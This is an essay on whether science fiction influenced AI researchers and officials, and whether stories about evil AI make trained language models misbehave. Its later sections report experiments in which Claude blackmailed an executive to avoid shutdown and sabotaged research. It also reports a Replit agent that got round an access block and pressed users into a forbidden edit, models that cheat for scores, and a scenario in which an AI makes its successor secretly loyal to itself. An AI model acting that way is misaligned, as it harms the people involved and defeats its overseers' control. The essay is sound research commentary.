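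Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is. A larger survey, *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (2022), covered 239 astronomers and space scientists at a British conference, and 69 per cent believed that science fiction had influenced their life or career choices. They may be right, but a survey of people who became scientists can't confirm it. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 teenagers who like computers read Asimov, and one in twenty goes into AI, among readers and non-readers alike. Then 40 of the future researchers have read Asimov and 10 haven't. Many of the 40 will sincerely credit him, although reading him made no difference to their career choice.

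### A sentence on page 47

Vernor Vinge was a novelist and a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University. In a foreword to his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalled wanting to write about interstellar empires, artificial intelligence and immortality, but facing the "inescapable consequences of unbridled optimism": if technology improved as fast as he hoped, the people or machines of the far future would be too intelligent for him to write about. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he says that science fiction writers came to feel an opaque wall across the future.

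Vinge made the argument mostly in nonfiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". His 1993 essay, presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Writing fiction seems to have led him to the problem, but the essay also relies on the statistician I. J. Good.

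Vinge's most consequential reader was probably Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. In an online post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalls borrowing *True Names and Other Dangers* from the library. He read on page 47 that human history would at a certain point reach "a kind of singularity" and the world would pass beyond human understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

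Yudkowsky's account is unusually good evidence that the book influenced him. He wrote it at 18, about two years after reading the book, so he had less time than most people to revise the memory. He could name the page, he published an essay on the subject within months, and he went on to spend his career on AI.

But the sentence he quotes is an argument and could have appeared in the *Omni* piece. He had also read other books first. In a joking post that December, Yudkowsky said people must read three books in the correct order. *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular science book, comes first and makes a young reader enthusiastic about technology. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* comes next, once the reader appreciates how important AI is, and adds detailed knowledge and a sense of the beauty of mathematics. *True Names* then turns the reader into a "FANATIC". He was replying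 to Damien Sullivan, who had read all three in a different order and had not become a fanatic. Yudkowsky blamed the order, but the simpler explanation is that a book's effect depends on what the reader already believes.

Vinge's book also didn't give Yudkowsky the views he is now known for, though it got him into the subject. In 1998 he wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible. He had come to think that superhuman minds might take people apart for spare atoms, but he still called the Singularity "the only sane way to go". He set up his institute in 2000 to help build such a mind, and only later decided that the alignment problem was so hard that people should stop trying to build one.

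Vinge's readers could also argue with him. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks that September debating the Singularity on an email list for people who wanted technology to transform humanity, and Vinge and Yudkowsky took part. Any influence Vinge had on this group came partly from his replies to their objections.

### The Culture's admirers

According to Nautilus, almost every technology billionaire was influenced by a science fiction novel he read as a teenager, and one example is Jeff Bezos with Banks's Culture series. But Bezos was 23 when the first Culture novel came out in 1987, so any influence the series had on him came in adulthood.

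Elon Musk has taken several names from science fiction. According to Big Think, he named three of SpaceX's floating landing platforms after Banks's starships, as a tribute to the books that inspired his interest in space. His company xAI named its chatbot Grok after a Martian word in Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*. In 2018, Musk called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks describes, though Banks's Culture has no money or private companies.

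Musk came closer to acting on the novels with brain implants. Many of Banks's characters have a neural lace, a mesh in the brain that connects them to machines. In 2016, Musk used Banks's term at a conference when he said people would need something like it to avoid becoming the house cats of a much more intelligent AI. He co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, that same year. Banks may well have given him the idea, but he could also have got it from the news, since surgeons had put experimental implants into patients more than ten years earlier. And the neural lace in the novels doesn't do what Musk wants, because people in the Culture can have one and still be little more than the Minds' pets.

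Musk's decision to help found OpenAI is better documented, because a lawsuit later made some of the emails public. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to him that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. Altman's stated reason was about a competitor. The summer before, Musk had also recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a work of philosophy rather than fiction.

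Near the end of his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, retells Banks's *The Player of Games* and says that the Culture rests on principles similar to his own. The novel's player defeats a cruel emperor at the emperor's own game, and Amodei takes this as an illustration of how decent values can win even in a contest designed for ruthless people. He leaves out the drone that blackmailed the player into taking part, so a reader who knew the novel only from the essay would think the player had chosen freely.

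Amodei brings in the novel after he has made his case, so it illustrates his conclusion but doesn't support it. Earlier in the essay, he warns against discussing AI in a "sci-fi" tone because it makes people take the claims less seriously. Banks may have influenced Amodei's hopes long before Amodei wrote the essay, but there is no way to tell from the essay.

### The vice president's reading

*AI 2027* is the only story in this group that a very senior official is known to have read while in office. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports that millions of people have read it, including the American vice president, JD Vance.

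Vance confirmed this himself. On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a podcast episode in which the columnist Ross Douthat talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. Vance appeared on the podcast within a week (RealClearReligion, 2025) and told Douthat that he hadn't listened to the earlier episode but had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on".

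Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if an AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In *AI 2027*, some committee members make much the same argument for continuing to use Agent-4, and nearly everyone dies in the ending where they win the vote.

Vance was worried about China long before he read the story, so his focus on China doesn't show that he took the idea of a race from it and missed the warning. Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, profiled him during the 2024 election campaign and found that he judged nearly every foreign policy question by its effect on China. Vance had also told a Senate hearing that year that when the heads of big AI companies talk about terrible dangers, the resulting rules may mainly protect those companies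 from competitors.

Vance's "I don't know" was new. In Paris in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he had said that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the future of AI. By May he was at least willing to consider a pause. *AI 2027* might explain the change, but so might the question, since Douthat asked about a machine that was already escaping control and the Paris speech was about regulation in general.

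Members of Congress were also talking about loss of control soon afterwards. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes a June 2025 House hearing at which one member asked whether a country could lose control of a superintelligence and another said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. The members quoted referred to what the witnesses had told them, and one raised the experiment in which Claude attempted blackmail, but none mentioned *AI 2027*.

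A later executive order, of 2 June 2026, looks like a better candidate, but Vance's remarks and the timing aren't enough to trace it to *AI 2027*. As Fortune (2026) reported, the order gives the government up to 30 days to check a powerful new model for dangers to national security before the company releases it. The review is voluntary, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly edited a draft of the rules. The order fits an ordinary worry about weapons and hacking at least as well as it fits the story. In the story, Agent-4 does its damage inside OpenBrain before the company sells it to anyone, so a review before launch could come too late. A reader who wanted to prevent those events would want to inspect the models that companies use internally.

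### Fiction in the argument about a pause

Kokotajlo's team has since written another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is openly meant to change policy. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Lawfare describes the method as "scenario scrutiny", or testing a proposal by writing out in detail how it might work.

The plan responds to Vance's question about whether China would pause too, whether or not Kokotajlo had him in mind, by having each country check the other. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and the equipment to monitor a new one would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to its cost. America might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that if the deal collapsed,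 each could destroy the other's data centres without bombing the other's territory. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and he thinks the plan would still carry roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe.

A scenario is useful because critics can object to a particular step, such as whether Canada would agree. Its weakness is that the writers decide what happens, as in any plot. Kokotajlo's team, for example, decides whether the Chinese government keeps its word.

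In January 2026, Amodei also used fiction in this debate, opening his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. In it, an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei argued at the time that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, wasn't feasible, though someone who wanted a pause could have used the same scene.

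### Which came first

People who think fiction set the agenda for AI safety can point to Yudkowsky and, before him, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. He explained the danger with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story of a couple who wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. But Wiener was also writing about a program that had learned to beat its programmer at draughts, so he might have got the idea from the program and then looked for a story that readers knew.

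Researchers have also influenced writers. I. J. Good advised Kubrick on *2001*, so a researcher who says HAL made her worry about AI may have got part of that worry from another researcher.

Kokotajlo has said that people at the leading AI companies find *AI 2027* less wild than the public does, because many of them already expect something like it. They are likely to recommend the story, but it can't be the source of that expectation. Joe Biden also seems to have been worried about AI before he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. He saw it before signing an executive order on AI in October 2023. His aide Bruce Reed, who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

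A film's influence on Ronald Reagan is much better documented. In June 1983 he saw *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a few days later whether this could really happen. A week later, the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. Even here, the worry predated the film. Its two screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been warning about such break-ins since 1967, and their film brought his argument to the president.

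AI fiction, too, seems most likely to matter because it can interest people in the subject and bring an expert's argument to someone who would never read the paper. The evidence that the field's ideas came from fiction is weak, apart from what Vinge discovered while trying to write stories. Fiction's influence is still important, because a president can act on only a few of the warnings that experts give.

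Better records could test this. Interviews given years later are the weakest evidence, since people tend to remember their past as leading up to what they now believe. Letters and diaries from the time are better, especially if they show what someone thought before and after reading the book. Wiscomb (2021), in *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, built an archive from the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to study how literature influenced his life and work. To learn whether a novel changed a decision, historians would want the memos that compared the options, since these could show whether the novel changed anyone's reasons.

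Odd details can also help trace influence, just as mapmakers sometimes add a fake street so that they can recognise a copy. Plenty of people could propose a treaty with China without having read *AI 2040*, but if an American official suggests putting data centres in Mongolia so that China can destroy them, it will be fairly obvious that the idea came from *AI 2040*.

Under American law, the public can request vice-presidential papers five years after an administration ends. If this administration ends on schedule, historians can start requesting Vance's in January 2034. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, about five years earlier.

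## What the stories do to AI systems trained on them

Researchers can study how stories affect a language model by training one copy with them and another without them, then comparing how the two behave. They can't make the same comparison for a person, so historians may never learn how reading *AI 2027* affected Vance.

Several groups have run experiments to test self-fulfilling misalignment, the hypothesis that AI systems behave badly partly because they learned from text in which AIs behave badly. The name comes from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. If the hypothesis is true, a novel about a treacherous computer may warn its human readers and also teach a language model how computers act.

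### From text to behaviour

Suppose a language model's training text contains 100 scenes in which an AI finds out that people are about to switch it off, and the AI fights back in 80 of them. A model that predicts this text well will give the AI in the next such scene about an 80 per cent chance of fighting back. The writers may have chosen those endings only because a plot needs conflict. The students in Budapest allowed for that, but the model's training doesn't require it to, because its task is to predict what writers write. It can learn that novels and news reports differ, but its predictions then depend on which of them a new situation resembles.

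In the next stage, called post-training, rewards teach the model to act as a helpful assistant in the situations the developers thought of. In a very different situation, this training offers little guidance, and the model may fall back on what it learned about AIs from the text it was first trained on.

Suppose the training text alone would make a model fight back 80 per cent of the time, and post-training alone would stop it from ever doing so. If post-training determines 99 per cent of the model's behaviour in ordinary conversation, the model fights back 0.8 per cent of the time (1 per cent of 80 per cent). If post-training determines only 30 per cent of its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, the model fights back 56 per cent of the time (70 per cent of 80 per cent). Real models don't mix the two influences so neatly, but developers can still remedy the problem by changing the text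 or by making post-training cover more situations.

### Four versions of a small model

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a language model, each trained on different text. The model had 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, which makes it tiny beside a commercial model. The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed about 9 per cent of the text, taking out most discussion of AI, including unfriendly mentions of characters such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of new documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs facing high-stakes choices and behaving badly in one version's set and well in the other's.

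The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude wrote from texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one. In a question drawn from the passage of *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs Agent-5, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to itself. The new documents covered the scenarios in about two-thirds of the questions. Tice and colleagues kept the other scenarios out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

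The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last column, all four versions had the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
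| Documents about good AIs added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The documents about good AIs cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent and worked about as well on questions they didn't cover. After post-training, they still made a difference of 25 percentage points. They also lowered the model's average score on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

The effect of the bad documents is harder to interpret. Each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50 per cent. The ordinary version's 45 per cent and the 51 per cent with bad documents are both close to that, and could come from a model that has learned little about what an AI should do. But when Tice and colleagues added bad documents only at the end of this stage of training, the rate rose to 74 per cent, well above chance. After post-training it was still 43 per cent.

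Surprisingly, the version trained on bad documents throughout behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away in a model whose training text contained many examples of it. If so, removing every fictional villain from that text could make later safety training harder.

This research did not test novels. AI models wrote all of the added documents, which included science fiction passages and film plots but also research papers, news articles and lectures. The filter removed safety research along with stories. Choosing between two written answers is also very different from acting on a decision. Each version cost about $35,000 to train, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

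### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's experiments used larger models and gave them tasks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known test, which Anthropic published in 2025. Claude Opus 4 monitored email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and read that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. In some versions of the test, it threatened to expose him up to 96 per cent of the time.

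In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Training in other skills might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on.

The researchers think the gap between Claude 4's safety training and the blackmail test is largely responsible for the model's behavior. Nearly all of the training consisted of conversations, while in the test the model works as an agent that can send email. In another test, which offered a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often as Claude and behaved worse when the researchers gave it another name. They suspect that it took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story, and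 that under another name it moved further from the character Anthropic had trained.

Their evidence against the other explanations is uneven. They point out that misbehaviour fell during their trial runs of post-training, which makes it unlikely that the safety training was rewarding blackmail. But those runs focused on safety, so they provide little evidence about whether training on difficult tasks such as coding had a bad side effect.

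Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on fictional stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, to change what the model expected of AIs. Training on a large collection of both reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Much of this material was in the style of blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of fiction alone.

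In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. A rate of 30 per cent, for example, would fall to between 10 and 23 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They narrated the AI's reasons and state of mind, as Face does for readers of *Crystal Society*, but these AIs had better reasons than Face. They set boundaries, stayed calm and didn't criticise themselves too harshly. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this display of good mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

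The researchers also trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, which was more efficient than training it on fiction. Although the AI only advises in these conversations, the training cut misbehaviour in the tests to about zero. Examples of an AI declining to do wrong in situations much like the tests reduced it only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour seems to matter more than the plot, though a story is one way to supply those reasons.

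### What the headlines added

These experiments measured how good stories changed a model's behavior, which doesn't show that bad stories had caused the blackmail. Good stories could reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from something else. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories," but they didn't test this by training a model without those stories.

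The Next Web's headline states as fact an explanation for Claude's blackmail that was given only as "most likely." Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) is more careful because its headline reports the explanation as an accusation. But Anthropic also encouraged the stronger reading. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, the company posted on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." That category is much broader than science fiction and includes news stories, forum arguments and research by people who want to prevent such behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter account for the public, traces the behaviour to the model's original training without naming science fiction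 as the source.

Some reports also misdescribed the remedy. Thubron (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, writes that more wholesome training material completely eliminated the blackmail, but in the experiment with documents and stories, the model still blackmailed people about one time in five. Anthropic does say that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. However, Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios built like the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations.

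IFLScience reports that a pseudonym made the model slightly more likely to blackmail people, but the naming experiment that Kutasov and colleagues describe was about sabotaging research.

The model could also have learned to blackmail from crime fiction. An affair, a deadline and a compromising email would make a good opening for a thriller with no AI in it, and a human character in that position might well try blackmail too. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticized *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's original study, for being too much like a story, as a reader points out in the discussion under *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*. That post proposes asking a model for a realistic prediction and checking whether a dramatic telling makes the prediction worse.

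The model may instead have arrived at this behavior by reasoning from its goal. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests, that it can't do so once it is decommissioned, and that it should therefore use the affair as leverage. A robot built to make pancakes could reason the same way about its off switch without having read any novels.

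To identify which kind of text leads models to blackmail people, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, each without one kind of text: stories about AIs, research and news about misaligned AIs, or thrillers. If only the model trained without stories about AIs did not blackmail people, science fiction would be the likely source. Tice and colleagues came closest to this experiment, but their filter removed the stories about AIs together with the research and news.

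### Five thousand helpful companions

Some people have tried to supply the good examples in bulk. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes the announcement of a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook for about five thousand novels in which AI goes well. Scott Siskind, who awarded the grant, co-wrote *AI 2027* as Scott Alexander. He and his colleagues had written, in what he says he thought was a joke, that if bad stories could make AIs bad, a few thousand good ones would solve alignment.

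Silverbook called his project Hyperstition, meaning an idea that helps make itself true. He had AI models write the novels, and *Silicon Morality Plays* describes the method. The models were bad at ending stories at the right point, so he gave them existing plots, many from public-domain books, and added three stock plot devices to each. In one novel, Huckleberry Finn has a supportive AI companion who, as Silverbook puts it, "doesn't turn evil in the third act."

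For the next collection, which he describes in *Special Persona Training*, he produced forty thousand stories of about ten thousand words each. They are about angelic beings who always help humanity, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. He planned to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings. This might avoid the bad reputation of AIs, since no existing story describes these beings.

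Tice and colleagues tried both kinds of story on their small model, and neither worked nearly as well as the documents they had written themselves. Telling the model that it was one of the angelic beings did give better results than the ordinary version gave. But the models trained on stories also had most discussion of AI filtered out of their training text. That filtering improved behaviour even without stories, so it may explain some or all of the gain.

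Silverbook concluded that fiction seemed to work less well than dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. He became "a bit more pessimistic" about stories as an efficient way to give an AI a character, and suggested trying something like CocoMelon, a very repetitive series of videos for toddlers.

That conclusion may be too hard on fiction. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around the test's own scenarios, and they accept that this resemblance may explain most of the difference. The novels were about a boy, a raft and the Mississippi as well as the AI. A fair comparison would present the same choices in a plain statement and in a story of the same length.

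Anthropic got better results with stories, perhaps because its models were larger or because its stories focused on the AI's reasons. The blackmail test also resembles a story, so a model that treats it as one may draw more on other stories than it would when answering a multiple-choice question.

*Machining Friction* criticizes Silverbook's texts as formulaic and probably very dull. That is a fair literary judgement, but he wrote them for models rather than people. He says the stories may need more repetition to work for a model, even though they may already have too much for human readers.

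### The case against worrying

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is the best-known opponent of the idea that stories about misaligned AI make AI systems misaligned. It has an interest in rejecting that idea, since people had told it to stop publishing frightening scenarios. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters much more than the text a model is first trained on. Claude, for example, doesn't usually behave like the Terminator, and it seems to share its developer's concern for animals, which most people who write on the internet and most fictional robots do not.

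The group expects post-training to matter even more as developers devote more of it to rewarding success at hard problems. Its example is an AI agent at the software company Replit that set out to edit a file its instructions told it to leave alone. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a program to get round the block and then tried to persuade users to make the edit. Both this behavior and the attack on Hugging Face could have arisen without the influence of fictional villains.

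The AI Futures Project also discusses a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats to get a high score. Claude then cheated more, but further training in good behaviour removed most of the effect.

Later results weaken this last argument. Tice and colleagues found that much of the benefit of good documents survived post-training, and Kutasov and colleagues found that models with a better start kept their lead through further training. Neither result settles the matter for the most advanced models. Tice and colleagues used a simple form of post-training aimed mostly at other dangers, such as toxic language, and the further training by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic was also about safety. Nobody has yet published an experiment that trains a model on good stories and then rewards it for months for finishing impossible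 tasks.

Turner told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He finds it suspicious that AIs misbehave in so many of the ways people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, or they may simply have been right. Researchers may also be more likely to find the kinds of misbehaviour they already know to look for.

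A science fiction writer commenting on the article preferred the second explanation. In his view, AIs in both fiction and reality resist being switched off because almost any goal gives them a reason to. Even if he is right, stories could still matter, because a model might be able to work out blackmail for itself but resort to it more often after reading about it.

### Whether authors should write differently

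When Anthropic published its explanation, Elon Musk asked on X whether it had been Yudkowsky's fault, then added, "Maybe me too." He was joking, but others seriously hope that authors will write better role models for AI. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* suggests that people who expect the worst from AI may get it, and argues for more hopeful fiction. Part of its evidence is that a chatbot wrote better prose when Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, and a colleague gave it more carefully written prompts. That result shows the value of a good prompt, but it doesn't test the effect of good novels in the training data.

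The AI Futures Project replies that one more story makes a negligible difference. The arithmetic supports this. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models read. Even in the small model's 500 billion tokens, that is about one part in four million. The extra documents that Tice and colleagues added were equivalent to some 38,000 novels. A famous book adds more than its own text, because reviews, jokes and study guides repeat its plot, but an author can't know in advance that a fictional computer will become as famous as HAL.

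Published AI research may be a worse influence on models than novels are. Transformer reports that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research, probably because its training data included the transcripts. Those transcripts were about Claude by name, so a model has much more reason to identify with the AI in them than with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

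Companies could also leave stories about AI villains out of the training data, or label them as bad examples so that the model learns to recognise the type. Alek Westover of Redwood Research points out another advantage of leaving some material out, which is that a model that has never read how people catch deceptive AIs would have to work out for itself how to avoid detection. That applies more to *AI 2027*, which describes noise tests and probes, than to *Colossus*.

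IFLScience reports Anthropic's claim about science fiction and mentions that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training on their books without permission. An author who never offered a novel as training data can reasonably say that its effect on Claude is Anthropic's problem. The AI Futures Project makes a more basic objection, comparing reliance on authors to getting into a self-driving car that takes its destination from the sum of all human writing, and then begging people not to write about Death Valley.

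Authors who still want to help a model don't have to make their AIs bland. Many of the good documents that Tice and colleagues used describe an AI that considers doing wrong and decides against it, which requires a temptation. Good behaviour on its own is hard to write about. Silverbook found this when he asked for stories in which a benevolent being reduces the risk of human extinction, and the obvious antagonist was Doctor Apocalypse.
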